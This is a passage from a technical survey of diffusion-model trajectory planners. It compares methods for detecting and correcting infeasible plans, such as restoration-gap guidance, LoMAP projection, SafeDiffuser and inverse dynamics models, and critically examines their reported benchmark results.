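| Test | What it needs | Infeasible plans it can miss | Feasible plans it can reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoration gap or likelihood | The diffusion model | Those the model has learned to produce | Rare ones |
| Forward-model residual | A model that predicts the next state | Those in places where that model is wrong | Those with unusual outcomes |
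| Ensemble disagreement | Several separately trained networks | Those on which all networks make the same mistake | Unfamiliar ones |
| Geometric check | A map or limits on motion | Violations that no rule covers | Those that break an overly strict rule |
| Simulation | A simulator and a controller | Violations outside the simulated physics | Those the controller cannot follow |

### Model likelihood during execution

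*Adaptive Online Replanning with Diffusion Models* (Zhou, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses likelihood to decide when an agent needs a new plan. As the agent moves, the method replaces the planned states with the observed ones. It then adds noise to this mixed sequence and computes the KL divergence between the model's denoising step and the exact one, which uses the clean sequence. When the two steps are Gaussians with the same covariance, this divergence is proportional to the squared error of the denoised estimate, so the likelihood test is another form of reconstruction error. It uses far less noise than the restoration gap, with diffusion steps 5, 10 and 15 out of 256 in the mazes.

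The method repairs the old plan when the likelihood is somewhat low and generates a new plan from pure noise when it is very low. The published pseudocode has the comparison backward, since it replans when the divergence is small. The thresholds in the appendix, 0.5 for a repair and 0.7 for a new plan, make sense only if a larger divergence means a worse plan.

In Maze2D, the estimated likelihood dropped sharply when the agent hit a wall. The likelihood method averaged 159.4 on the three mazes, against 119.5 for Diffuser. Much of that gain may come simply from replanning, because Diffuser commits to one plan in the mazes. A comparison on hopper-medium-expert is more informative because all the methods used the same number of denoising steps. Replanning when the observed state strayed too far from the planned one beat replanning at fixed intervals, and the likelihood method did best.

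The drop at the wall came after the collision, when the observed states no longer matched the plan. The drop shows that the test can detect a failing plan during execution, which is easier than detecting an infeasible plan in advance. Zhou and colleagues also found that likelihood was insensitive to some planning failures, and recommend combining it with other signals.

### Residuals of a forward dynamics model

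The residual of a forward dynamics model f at step t is the difference between the planned next state and the one the model predicts, s_{t+1} − f(s_t, a_t). A rare plan can have a small residual as long as each action leads to the planned next state, even though a density test would rate the plan as unlikely.

*Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making* (2025) tests plans against the dynamics model with a squared residual, which corresponds to a Gaussian error around the predicted state. The paper explains that an exact-match rule would give zero probability to every plan that deviates from the model, so it could not rank a tiny deviation above a large one.

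SAGE (Lu et al., 2026) measures prediction error in learned representations of the states. It first trains an encoder to make future states predictable from recent ones, then trains a second network to predict the next encoded state from the current one and the action. The test averages the absolute prediction error over a plan's first 10 transitions.

Lu and colleagues tested detection on a mix of real transitions and transitions whose actions they had swapped. The table compares SAGE's AUROC with that of two simpler models that predict the state directly.

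| Tasks | Linear model | Neural network | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo locomotion | 0.883 | 0.927 | 0.980 |
| Maze2D | 0.991 | 0.983 | 0.993 |
| Kitchen | 0.834 | 0.646 | 0.987 |
| AntMaze | 0.825 | 0.805 | 0.940 |

The encoder is clearly useful in the kitchen, where the state has 60 entries, and adds almost nothing in Maze2D. But these results are for swapped actions, which may be easier to detect than the errors in guided plans. For example, the linear model detects swapped actions with an AUROC of 0.991, but it predicts the change in state as a linear function of position, velocity and action, so it cannot represent a wall. A smooth path through a wall could therefore have a very small residual under this model.

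Lu and colleagues tested SAGE on wall crossings, using 500 candidate plans at a time to make selecting an overrated plan more likely. Ranking by value alone selected some plans that crossed walls or left the maze, and SAGE suppressed them. The paper shows this in plots of 100 trajectories but doesn't give a count of the infeasible plans. Checking 50 candidates with SAGE added 6.8% to the planning time on average, far less than a full restoration of every plan would add.

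The test window has to be short. Performance fell when it covered 20 or more transitions. Lu and colleagues attribute this to growing prediction errors and to averaging, which hides brief violations. One violation of size 1 adds 0.1 to an average over 10 steps but only 0.03 over 32. With a short window, however, a wall crossing at step 25 goes unchecked until the agent has moved closer and replanned, and by then it may already be heading for a dead end.

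An average of absolute residuals also misses consistent optimism. Suppose the real system has random errors with standard deviation 1, and a 32-step plan assumes a favorable error of 0.5 at every step. The plan's average absolute residual is 0.5, lower than the 0.8 typical of real transitions, so the plan appears more realistic than the recorded data. But the sum of its errors is 2.8 standard deviations above average, which would happen by chance about once in 400 tries. Adding up the signed residuals in the direction of higher reward would detect this. Guided plans could plausibly have this error because return guidance favors lucky outcomes.

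### Ensemble disagreement

Disagreement within an ensemble can serve as a warning when no single model is reliable. *Adaptive Planning with Generative Models under Uncertainty* (2024) trains several inverse dynamics models and replans when their predicted actions disagree too much. On the hopper and walker medium-expert tasks, three or four networks were enough for robust performance. The method completed 1,000 steps in under 25 seconds, compared with more than 23 minutes for Decision Diffuser, because it replanned much less often. On the hopper task, a lower disagreement threshold led to higher rewards.

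*Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance through Uncertainty-Based Adaptive Planning with Diffusion* (2024) uses a similar ensemble to detect obstacles. Its signal is the total entropy of the averaged action probabilities, which is high when the networks disagree but also when the right action is random. For example, if every network gives two actions a probability of 50% each, the entropy is high although the networks agree. The earlier paper also tested a version that uses disagreement alone, which avoids this false alarm.

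These experiments measure rewards and speed, so they do not show how many infeasible plans the ensembles detect. Like a single inverse dynamics model, an ensemble can also return an action for an impossible transition, and its networks can agree on that action. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) estimates uncertainty in the driving plans themselves and uses it to make the driving agent safer.

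### Geometric checks and simulation

If a map is available, checking a plan for wall collisions is simple and needs no training. The check must cover both the states and the lines between successive states, because two free positions can lie on opposite sides of a thin wall. Lee, Luo and colleagues used a wall check on CompDiffuser, a planner that joins short overlapping segments into long plans. They sampled 20 plans for each of five tasks in a giant AntMaze, and only 15% to 60% of the plans per task avoided the walls. A plan can pass this check even if a four-legged robot cannot walk along it.

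*DreamControl* (2025) shows how much manual work such rules can require. Its diffusion model generates motions for a humanoid robot without accounting for objects in the scene, such as the platform that holds the target. Some motions collide with these objects, and others are too dynamically unrealistic for the robot's controller to track. The researchers wrote filters with separate limits for different tasks, including one that rejects unnecessarily deep squats. For several other tasks, they picked a single trajectory by hand.

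Simulation tests what would happen if a controller tried to follow the plan. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) does this for driving, where the diffusion model produces positions for the car but no steering or acceleration commands. A tracking controller computes those commands, and a simple vehicle model turns them into a path that the car could drive. The safety check then applies to this path instead of the planned positions. A sharp corner in the plan may become a wide curve that hits a parked car, and a check of the planned positions would miss that collision.

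The result depends on the controller as well as the plan, since a better controller might take the corner more tightly. It also depends on the simulator's physics. PC-Diffuser uses a kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as a bicycle whose tires never slip, so the check could approve a turn that the car cannot make on ice.

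## Correcting plans while they are being sampled

Rejecting an infeasible plan does not give the agent a feasible one. Other methods change the sampling process so that it produces fewer infeasible plans. Most pull each plan toward recorded behavior, while others impose hand-written constraints or use a model of the robot's dynamics.

### Restoration gap guidance

Lee, Kim and Choi turned their detector, the restoration gap, into a second guidance term. Measuring the gap at every denoising step would be far too slow, so they trained a network to predict it:

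1. Diffuser generates 500,000 plans.
2. For each plan, the diffusion model restores several noisy copies (10 in the large maze, 64 in locomotion), and the average distance gives the measured gap.
3. A gap predictor Ĝ learns to estimate this gap from a plan and its noise level.
4. During planning, the sampler shifts the mean of each denoising step by αΣ^i(∇Ĵ − β∇Ĝ) instead of αΣ^i∇Ĵ. The number β sets how strongly the planner avoids large gaps.

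Generating the plans took 30 to 50 hours on one GPU, and training the predictor took another 5 to 8 hours. The table shows the average scores. Its last column adds a penalty, described in the next subsection.

| Benchmark | Diffuser | Gap guidance | Gap guidance with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-Large | 123.5 | 135.4 | 143.9 |
| Block stacking | 48.8 | 58.2 | 61.0 |
| Locomotion | 75.3 | 81.2 | 81.6 |

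The gain in the large maze is several times its standard error. In the two smaller mazes, where infeasible plans are less common, gap guidance changed the score by 2 points or less. Lee, Kim and Choi also tried three other measures of plan quality as guidance in the large maze. The score was 126.9 with the rarity score, 127.0 with a discriminator and 128.9 with the realism score. The restoration gap worked best of the four.

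The locomotion gain is less certain. Almost all of it comes from three of the nine datasets, and the largest gain, from 58.5 to 82.5, is on hopper-medium. But Diffuser's more widely cited scores are 74.3 on that dataset and 77.5 on average, rather than 58.5 and 75.3. Using those scores reduces the average gain from 5.9 points to 3.7. Lee, Kim and Choi also chose α, β and the penalty weight separately for each dataset, using 15 test episodes per setting. The reported scores are also averages over 15 episodes, and if these were the same episodes, the scores are somewhat too high.

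On hopper-medium-expert, gap guidance worked best with α = 0.1, a thousand times the 0.0001 that Janner and colleagues had used for Diffuser. It scored 109.6, slightly above Diffuser. Without a run at α = 0.1 and β = 0, we can't tell whether subtracting the gap gradient made the stronger guidance usable or whether α = 0.1 was harmless on this dataset anyway.

The method may work partly as extra denoising. The published training formula computes the target gap from the noisy plan, not from the clean plan behind it. Restoring a noisy plan removes its noise, so the noise makes up much of the gap. Reducing the gap therefore moves the plan in roughly the direction the diffusion network would move it anyway.

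### Exploiting the gap predictor

The gap predictor has the same weakness as the return predictor because it is also a learned network whose gradient the sampler follows. Guidance can lower the predicted gap either by making the plan more feasible or by moving the plan to a region where the prediction is too low.

Lee, Kim and Choi found signs of the second effect in the large maze, where performance with plain gap guidance fell as they increased the planning budget. More computation should help if the predictor is accurate, and they attribute the decline to adversarial plans. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. A more direct test would measure the real restoration gaps of the guided plans. If the predicted gap kept falling while the measured gap did not, the sampler would be exploiting the predictor.

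Their remedy uses an attribution map, which gives each transition in a plan a number for how much it contributes to the predicted gap. They penalize the map's total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighboring entries. Suppose the entries add up to 10. If they all fall on one transition in the middle of the plan, the total variation is 20. If they are spread evenly over ten neighboring transitions, it is only 2. The full shift becomes

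αΣ^i(∇Ĵ − β∇Ĝ − λ∇TV(M))

where M is the attribution map, TV is its total variation and λ is the penalty weight.

Lee, Kim and Choi reason that a large gap normally comes from a sequence of transitions, so a single transition with a very high attribution is probably an outlier. But in their own maze results, the attribution maps highlight the transitions that cross a wall or turn abruptly, which suggests that a concentrated map can be a correct warning. The penalty could then remove the wall crossing, or it could shift the plan so that the crossing no longer stands out in the map.

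The penalty may also help by steering the plan away from places where a tiny change alters the prediction a lot, since adversarial errors are most likely there. Many attribution methods are based on the predictor's gradient, so their maps tend to vary less where the gradient is small, and penalizing variation in the maps favors those places. The penalty would do little about a smooth error, such as a prediction that stays too low across a whole region without data.

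Lee, Kim and Choi tested penalty weights of 0, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5 while increasing the planning budget, and every positive weight beat zero. Performance rose with the weight at first and then declined. With a weight of 3, the large-maze score rose from 135.4 to 143.9. Three ways of computing the attribution map gave scores between 142.7 and 143.9, so the choice of map hardly matters there. In locomotion, the penalty added only 0.4 points. The plans there are much shorter, which may make the gap easier to predict.

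### Projection onto nearby recordings

LoMAP, short for local manifold approximation and projection, avoids a second learned predictor altogether. Lee and Choi developed it to counter inexact guidance. After each guided denoising step, LoMAP does the following:

1. It estimates the clean plan behind the current noisy one, using the diffusion network and Tweedie's formula.
2. It finds the 5 to 20 recorded trajectories most similar to that estimate. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two plans, treated as long lists of numbers.
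3. It adds noise to these neighbors, at the level of the current plan.
4. It applies principal component analysis to the noisy neighbors, which finds the directions in which they vary most. It keeps enough directions to account for 99% of the variance.
5. It projects the current plan onto the subspace that these directions span, which removes every other component.

The last step replaces τ with UUᵀτ, where the columns of U are the directions from step 4. This formula works only if the principal component analysis skips its usual first step of subtracting the neighbors' average. Otherwise the projection would erase whatever the neighbors have in common.

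The method needs no training, but the planner must store the recorded trajectories and search them as it samples. Lee and Choi use an index that groups similar trajectories, so each search covers only a few groups. They also project only in the middle and late denoising steps, which saves time and can improve the results.

| Benchmark | Without LoMAP | With LoMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-Large | 123.0 | 151.9 |
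| Locomotion, average | 77.5 | 82.8 |
| AntMaze, average | 13.3 | 34.2 |
| AntMaze with a hierarchical planner, average | 55.3 | 86.7 |

The hierarchical planner in the last row first generates widely spaced subgoals and then fills in the motion between them. Without LoMAP, many of its subgoal sequences passed through walls. The 31-point improvement is the most convincing result in the table, and the score rose on all four tasks.

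Part of the improvement in Maze2D-Large may come from shorter plans. Lee and Choi used 256 steps there, while the usual Diffuser setting is 384. The agent earns a reward for every step it spends at the goal during an 800-step episode. If it reaches the goal at the end of its plan, it has 544 steps left with the shorter plan and 416 with the longer one, or 31% more. LoMAP's score was 23% higher. In the medium maze, both planners used 256 steps, and the score rose from 121.5 to 131.0. But Lee, Kim and Choi had already measured 129.8 for plain Diffuser in that maze.

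Counting wall crossings gives more direct evidence. The next table shows the share of start-goal pairs in the large maze for which at least one sampled plan crossed a wall.

| Plans per pair | Diffuser | Gradient that avoids known walls | LoMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.38 |

LoMAP produced crossings for fewer pairs, although more than a third still had at least one. The failures are concentrated in some pairs, which seem to produce crossings almost every time, while most pairs rarely do. If every Diffuser plan had the same independent chance of crossing a wall, a rate of 0.50 with 10 plans would imply about 0.88 with 30, well above the observed 0.66. LoMAP's rate hardly changes as the number of plans grows. LoMAP may have no suitable recordings near the difficult pairs, but the paper doesn't examine those pairs.

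The middle column comes from a method that Lee and Choi adapted for comparison. It represents the walls as spheres and adds a gradient that pushes the plan out of them. Although this method was given the locations of the walls, it did worse than LoMAP, which used only the recordings. Lee and Choi suggest that gradients work poorly when the free space has such a complicated shape.

### The limits of projection

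A projection removes only the parts of a plan that lie outside the subspace. Suppose a plan is described by two numers, its forward progress and its sideways offset, and the neighbors are (10, −1) and (10, 1), which pass an obstacle on the left and right. Their combinations include (10, 0), which hits the obstacle, so the projection leaves that plan unchanged. This is most likely to happen when the estimated clean plan is an average of two routes, because its nearest neighbors then come from both.

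Strong guidance can also push a plan far beyond the data without leaving the subspace. If the neighbors differ in speed, the subspace contains plans much faster than any of them. Cosine similarity doesn't prevent this, since doubling every entry in a plan doesn't change which neighbors it has. LoMAP is therefore a weak defense against a return predictor that overrates extreme versions of recorded behavior.

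Projection can also damage good plans, such as the V-shaped ones that Diffuser made by joining straight recordings. If the recordings move at constant speed, every combination of them is also a straight line at constant speed, so the subspace contains no V. For example, a plan that rises from height 0 to height 1 and returns to 0 projects onto the straight lines as a level path at height 0.5, which misses both the start and the goal. Resetting the fixed start and goal would then leave a jump at each end. The noise that LoMAP adds to the neighbors makes the actual projection more complicated but does not supply the missing V shape.

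Lee and Choi acknowledge that staying close to old data can restrict new behavior. They suggest adding synthetic trajectories that join pieces of different recordings. Another option would be to project short segments instead of whole plans, so that each half of the V could match a different recording.

LoMAP can keep a rare plan if its route appears in at least a few recordings. When Lee and Choi added LoMAP to their sampling of unusual maze plans, it removed many of the wall crossings and kept feasible shortcuts. It also preserved more variety than gap guidance, which had concentrated the plans on a narrower set of routes.

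### Voting among sampled plans

*Resisting Stochastic Risks in Diffusion Planners with the Trajectory Aggregation Tree* (Feng, Gu and colleagues, 2024) leaves denoising unchanged and combines the sampled plans into a tree, with each plan as a branch. Where two plans have similar states, their branches merge, and the merged node gains weight. The agent moves to the heaviest node that follows its current state. The method then removes the branches the agent did not take and adds newly sampled plans to the remaining tree, so older plans still affect later decisions.

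The method needs no training and improved scores on every task tested. Scores rose from 123.0 to 133.4 on Maze2D-Large, from 51.4 to 60.2 on block stacking, and from 77.5 to 81.3 on locomotion. Adding it to gap guidance raised the locomotion average from 81.2 to 84.0, which suggests that the two methods correct partly different errors. It can also save time. On hopper-medium, Feng and colleagues cut planning time from 1.68 to 0.55 seconds per action by reusing old plans as starting points and reducing the number of denoising steps from 20 to 6. The score was still higher than Diffuser's with 6 steps, but fell well below it with 4.

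The analysis assumes that bad states occur independently in different plans, each with a probability below one half. Under these assumptions, adding plans makes the majority more likely to be right. With 60 plans and a 40% chance of a bad state in each, the majority is bad about 6% of the time. If the chance is 60%, the majority is bad about 94% of the time, so voting makes the outcome worse. Strong guidance could raise the chance above one half, because the same faulty return predictor pushes every plan in the same direction.

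The heaviest node can lead to a bad plan even when most plans are good. If 40% of the plans run into an obstacle, 30% pass it on the left and 30% pass it on the right, the heaviest node leads into the obstacle. To avoid this, the bad plans must also be scattered, or the good ones must agree. In one maze example, only 5 of 64 Diffuser plans contained impossible transitions, and the tree filtered them out, but that planner used no return guidance.

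### Learning where to start

A deterministic sampler turns each starting noise into exactly one plan. Ki and colleagues use this in Prior Guidance, which leaves the diffusion model fixed and learns which starting noise leads to good plans. The planner draws the noise from a learned Gaussian that depends on the current state, rather than from a standard Gaussian. Training raises the estimated value of the resulting plans and penalizes the learned Gaussian's distance from the standard one.

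The penalty measures the distance between two Gaussian distributions, so it has a simple formula. If the spread stays at 1 and the mean shifts by a vector m, the penalty is ½‖m‖². A shift of 3 in one entry gives a penalty of 4.5, as does a shift of 0.1 in each of 900 entries. Measuring the same distance between finished plans would require densities that diffusion models do not readily provide. If the sampler matches noise and plans one to one, the two distances are equal. Ki and colleagues note that this matching is only approximate with a limited number of denoising steps.

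To avoid computing gradients through the whole denoising process, they train another network to predict a plan's value directly from its starting noise. This network could be exploited too, but training keeps updating it on plans from the current starting distribution. The updates correct the new network's own errors, but not errors in the original value estimate it learns to copy. The shortcut barely reduced performance, while directly training the diffusion planner to maximize value took up to ten times as long in AntMaze.

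The method draws only one plan at planning time, but on average it still scored higher than picking the top-rated of many unguided plans in the mazes (164.6 against 158.5), AntMaze (83.4 against 79.9) and the kitchen (81.3 against 74.8), although it scored slightly lower in Maze2D-Large. These scores can't be compared with those of LoMAP or gap guidance, because Ki and colleagues started from a stronger planner than Diffuser.

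The penalty keeps plans close to what the unguided model would produce, including its mistakes. If the unguided model often generates plans that cross a certain wall and the critic overrates them, a small shift in the starting noise may be enough to produce such a plan.

### Hard constraints during denoising

None of these methods can guarantee that a plan stays out of a forbidden area. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDiffuser*, offer such a guarantee for constraints that a person can write as b(x) ≥ 0, where x is a planned state and b is differentiable. After each denoising step, the method looks at the change v that the diffusion model proposes for each state. It then solves a quadratic program, an optimization problem with a fast standard solution, to find the closest change u that satisfies

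∇b(x) · u + ρ·b(x) ≥ 0

where ρ is a positive constant. Suppose b(x) = x, so that positive positions are safe, and ρ = 0.5. A state at 1 may move toward the boundary at a rate of at most 0.5, and the limit tightens as it gets closer. A state at −1 must move toward safety at a rate of at least 0.5.

The constraint can trap states on opposite sides of an obstacle. Early in sampling, some states of a plan may lie to the left of the obstacle and others to the right, and the constraint then prevents them from passing through it to join each other. The finished plan may jump from one side to the other, even though each state is allowed. Xiao and colleagues therefore offer two variants that start with a looser constraint and tighten it as the noise falls.

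In the SafeDiffuser maze test, Diffuser's plans violated the added constraints by up to about 1 unit. SafeDiffuser reduced the violation to less than a millionth of a unit. The score also fell, from 1.02 to between 0.76 and 0.81 depending on the variant, although scores varied widely between runs. Some loss is unavoidable if the constraint blocks the best route. Each denoising step took 0.106 seconds instead of 0.007. On a robot arm with joint limits, the reward rose from 0.65 to 0.93, perhaps because the limits prevented collisions.

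The guarantee covers the planned states at the end of denoising but not the path between them, and it does not mean that the robot can follow the plan. Xiao and colleagues leave known robot dynamics and constraints learned from data to future work.

### When safety corrections cause infeasible plans

A strong safety correction can make a plan worse in other ways. Yang, Lee and Han (2026), in *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser*, call this manifold rupture and give a condition for it. Let d be the plan's distance from the data manifold, f the part of the safety force that points away from the manifold, C the largest possible pull from the diffusion network, and R a bound on the effect of curvature. If

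d(f − C) > R/2

then the expected squared distance from the manifold grows in the next sufficiently small denoising step.

This describes a single step, and later steps can pull the plan back. It also assumes that the network's pull is bounded, whereas a perfect denoiser's pull grows without limit as the noise disappears. But SafeDiffuser's correction is also unbounded, since it is as large as the constraint requires. When the two conflict in the final step, the plan still satisfies the constraint.

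In the large maze, Yang and colleagues found that the median safety force was 78.7 times as strong as the diffusion network's score where the constraint was active. That makes rupture plausible, but the comparison ignores direction. A large correction could also move a plan along the manifold, from one feasible route to another.

Their main experiment placed a round forbidden area near a narrow passage and ran 100 episodes with random starts and goals.

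| Method | Success | Hit a wall | Entered the forbidden area | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 52% | 26% | 21% | 0.7 s |
| SafeDiffuser | 36% | 40% | 23% | 40.7 s |
| Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser | 98% | 2% | 0% | 1.0 s |

SafeDiffuser's planned states stayed just outside the forbidden area, yet the agent entered it in 23% of episodes. Evidently, either the agent did not follow the plans exactly or the plans crossed the area between two planned states. Wall collisions also rose from 26% to 40%, as one would expect if safety corrections pushed plans off the data manifold. With 100 episodes per method, that increase is only a little more than twice its standard error.

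Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser applies the constraint before denoising starts. It groups the recorded states into about 60 nodes and connects two nodes if a recording moves from one to the other within a fixed number of steps. It removes the nodes in the forbidden area and searches for a short route through the rest, preferring connections that occur often in the data. A diffusion model then fills in each segment between two fixed states, without any safety gradient.

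The large improvement has more than one cause. The new planner also uses short segments and varies the plan length, while Diffuser and SafeDiffuser always plan 384 steps. Even without safety gradients, Diffuser hit a wall in 26% of episodes, so better route planning must account for much of the difference. The recorded transitions also matter, since success fell from 98% to 80% when Yang and colleagues chose connections by distance alone.

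The diffusion model matters as well. Yang and colleagues replaced it with straight lines and smooth curves between the chosen states of two walking robots. These paths stayed further within the height limit, but a smooth, safe path between two postures is not necessarily one a robot can follow. The scores fell from 0.50 to at most 0.02 for the walker and from 0.45 to at most 0.06 for the hopper.

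The graph returns only one route, and it works best when similar states allow similar next moves. In manipulation they may not, because the same arm position can allow very different moves depending on whether the hand holds an object. The diffusion segments can also enter a forbidden area between two safe nodes.

### Feasibility under the real dynamics

Staying close to recorded data can indirectly improve a plan's dynamics. Lee and Choi measured how far each planned next state was from the one the simulator produced. LoMAP reduced the squared error on all nine locomotion datasets, by between 8% and 39%. These tasks use return guidance, so this is better evidence about guided plans than the maze results. But most of the error remained, and without a measurement at α = 0, it's unclear how much of it guidance caused.

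A planner can enforce the dynamics more directly if it has a model of them. *D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026) combines safety guidance with model predictive control, which uses such a model to optimize a short sequence of actions. It refines the plan with the controller at every denoising step, because a controller run only on the finished plan may not find a feasible solution if that plan is poor. In simulations of a robot arm with fixed and moving obstacles, this improved safety, success and planning efficiency over earlier methods. Sayar and colleagues also tested it on a physical arm.

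| Method | Likeness to data | Known constraints | Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoration gap guidance | Through a learned gap predictor | No | Indirectly |
| LoMAP | Through nearby recordings | No | Indirectly |
| Trajectory aggregation tree | Through agreement among sampled plans | No | Indirectly |
| Prior Guidance | Through a penalty on the starting noise | No | Indirectly |
| SafeDiffuser | Only through the diffusion model | Yes, for planned states | No |
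| Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser | Through recorded connections and short segments | Yes, for graph nodes | Indirectly |
| D-SafeMPC | Only through the diffusion model | Yes | Through a control model |

The approach in the last row needs a control model. An engineer can write one for a robot arm in free space, but contact with the ground or with loose objects is much harder to model. In offline reinforcement learning, the planner usually has only the recordings, so it would have to learn the dynamics from the same limited data it uses to learn everything else.

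## What inverse dynamics models can and cannot repair

Instead of generating actions as part of the plan, many planners compute them from the planned states with an inverse dynamics model.

### Actions that do not match the planned states

Diffuser plans states and actions together but does not guarantee that the first action will produce the planned next state. Suppose a robot at position 0 moves by exactly the value of its action, and the plan pairs an action of 0.4 with a next state of 0.9. The robot ends up at 0.4, but the return predictor scored a plan in which it reached 0.9. *AdaptDiffuser* (Liang, Mu and colleagues, 2023) criticizes earlier planners for treating such plans as feasible. Strong guidance can widen the mismatch, especially late in sampling.

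Decision Diffuser avoids the mismatch by generating only states. An inverse model h then computes each action from two successive states, a_t = h(s_t, s_{t+1}), which would give 0.9 in the example. Both networks learn from the same recordings, with the loss

L = E‖ε − ε_θ(τ^i, y)‖² + E‖a_t − h(s_t, s_{t+1})‖²

The first term of the loss is the usual noise-prediction error, with the label y left blank in a quarter of the training examples. The second is the inverse model's error in predicting the recorded action. The diffusion network and the inverse model share no parameters, so minimizing the sum is the same as training them separately. The diffusion network therefore learns nothing from the inverse model about which states an action can connect.

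Ajay and colleagues give two reasons for leaving actions out of the diffusion model. Actions are often discrete, while states are usually continuous. Joint torques also change abruptly from one step to the next, which makes them harder to predict than states. They tested the second reason on a simulated arm that pushes a block, comparing a model that diffuses states and actions together with one that diffuses only states, both with classifier-free guidance. When the actions were smooth changes in the gripper's position, the state-action model succeeded in 87.3% of trials and the state-only model in 87.8%. When the actions were torques, the figures were 71.8% and 84.7%. The state-only model also scored higher on all three hopper datasets, though by only half a point on medium-expert.

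Decision Diffuser's advantage over Diffuser depends on fairly predictable dynamics. With torque control and no added randomness, it scored 84.7% to Diffuser's 72.4%. When random actions replaced a tenth of the chosen ones, the two were almost level, at 53.2% and 52.3%.

### Joint and separate action generation

Lu and colleagues made the largest comparison of the two designs in a 2025 study for which they trained and evaluated more than 6,000 models. They first searched for the best planner, which generated its actions separately, and then changed its components one at a time. The table shows average scores for plans that contain every state and for plans that contain only every second state (Kitchen) or every fifth (the mazes).

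| Benchmark | Every state, separate | Every state, joint | Fewer states, separate | Fewer states, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D | 142.4 | 151.1 | 149.2 | 162.0 |
| Kitchen | 77.5 | 52.3 | 81.3 | 58.3 |
| AntMaze | 57.8 | 44.2 | 29.6 | 1.6 |

Lu and colleagues describe joint and separate generation as comparable in Maze2D, although joint generation did slightly better at these settings. Separate generation was clearly better in Kitchen and AntMaze. Lu and colleagues suggest that modeling states and actions together becomes harder when the actions have more dimensions.

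Their own follow-up experiments give that explanation little support. These used eight datasets for a simulated hand and arm with about 30 actuated joints, far more than the robots in Kitchen or AntMaze have. Separate generation averaged 69.5 and joint generation 67.9. On door-opening data that came partly from an imitation policy, joint generation scored 15.2 and separate generation 1.5.

Other settings can affect performance as much as the choice of design. On one large AntMaze dataset, the separate design scored 72.4 when the plan included every state, 2.6 with every fifth state and 80.0 with every twenty-fifth. The search for the best planner may also have favored the separate design, since the other settings were chosen to suit it. The standard errors measure variation across 500 test episodes, not across training runs.

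More importantly, the comparison measures return, not feasibility. Separate generation could raise the return by producing better actions even if the planned states were no more feasible. The planner also sampled its plans without reward guidance and executed the one its critic rated highest, so the results provide little evidence about strongly guided plans.

Both designs remain in use. *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) has one version that generates states and actions together, used for a simulated cheetah and ant, and another that generates only states. *Efficient Diffusion Planning with Temporal Diffusion* (2025) also has both versions. Its planner leaves distant states partly noisy, but the state-only version must fully denoise the next state before the inverse model can use it.

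### Two plans that an inverse model cannot repair

Suppose a robot can move at most 1 unit per time step and the plan requires a move of 3. The recordings contain no such move, so the inverse model must extrapolate. At best, its action points in the right direction, the controller limits the action to 1, and the robot ends up 2 units short. If the later planned moves are only 0.5 units each, the robot can catch up in four steps, provided the inverse model uses the robot's actual position. If the plan continues to require 3 units per step, the robot falls another 2 units behind at every step.

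Now suppose a thin wall is 0.2 units ahead and the plan moves the robot 0.5 units forward, to the other side. A move of 0.5 is common in the recordings, so the inverse model returns an ordinary action. The action is within the limits and both states are valid, but the robot hits the wall.

For the navigation tasks, Lu and colleagues gave their inverse dynamics model the difference between the two states instead of the states themselves, because this may help it generalize. A network that receives only the displacement returns the same action whether or not a wall is in the way.

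Even a perfect inverse model could do no more than choose the action that brings the robot closest to the planned state. If f(s, a) is the state that really follows action a, the remaining error is

min_a ‖s_{t+1} − f(s_t, a)‖

When this is above zero, no action reaches the planned state. A learned inverse model does not detect this, because its training data contains only transitions that some action produced. It can choose actions to fit the planned states, but it cannot repair a plan that contains an unreachable state.

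Ajay and colleagues assume that when Decision Diffuser combines several conditions, each pair of successive states still comes from the same distribution as the demonstrations, because otherwise the inverse model can make errors. Strong guidance can also break this assumption. *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control* (2025) moves planned states to satisfy safety constraints and then uses an inverse model to keep the actions consistent with them. This works only if the robot can still reach the new states.

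An inverse model can also cause a feasible plan to fail. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025), which introduced CompDiffuser, gives an example in which the plan is valid but the inverse model's actions leave a four-legged robot stuck at a right turn.

Averaging may cause such errors. Suppose a plan contains only every tenth state, and the robot can reach the next one by passing a post on either side. Half the recordings start with a sideways action of −1 and half with +1. An inverse model trained with squared error returns their mean, 0, which sends the robot into the post. *DPDP* instead uses a diffusion model to sample one of the possible actions, with classifier-free guidance to make the action follow the planned transition more closely. Lu and colleagues found that diffusion and ordinary inverse models performed about equally well, so averaging may seldom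 matter on their benchmarks. Neither kind of model can repair a plan whose next state is unreachable.

### Checking the computed action

A cycle check can detect some unreachable states. It feeds the computed action to a forward model, which predicts the next state, and compares the prediction with the plan:

mismatch = ‖s_{t+1} − f̂(s_t, h(s_t, s_{t+1}))‖

f̂ is the learned forward model. The check adapts the forward-model residual to plans that contain no actions. In the first example, an accurate forward model predicts a move of 1 instead of 3, so the mismatch is 2. In the second, a model that has learned about the wall predicts that the robot stops after 0.2 units, so the mismatch is 0.3. But if the recorded controller always avoided the wall, the forward model may predict a normal move of 0.5, in which case the mismatch is zero and the plan passes. Both networks learn from the same recordings,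 so both can easily fail to account for the wall.

A large mismatch does not prove that the plan is infeasible, because the inverse model may have chosen the wrong action. A search over all allowed actions could settle this, given an accurate forward model. In *DDAT*, Bouvier, Ryu and colleagues (2025) use a simulator and such a search to measure how far planned states are from reachable ones, but they could not make the search accurate enough to evaluate state-only plans for the cheetah or for two real models of four-legged robot.

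A threshold strict enough to catch a small jump could also reject many good plans. If it wrongly flags 1% of feasible transitions, and these errors are independent, it will reject more than a quarter of feasible 32-step plans.

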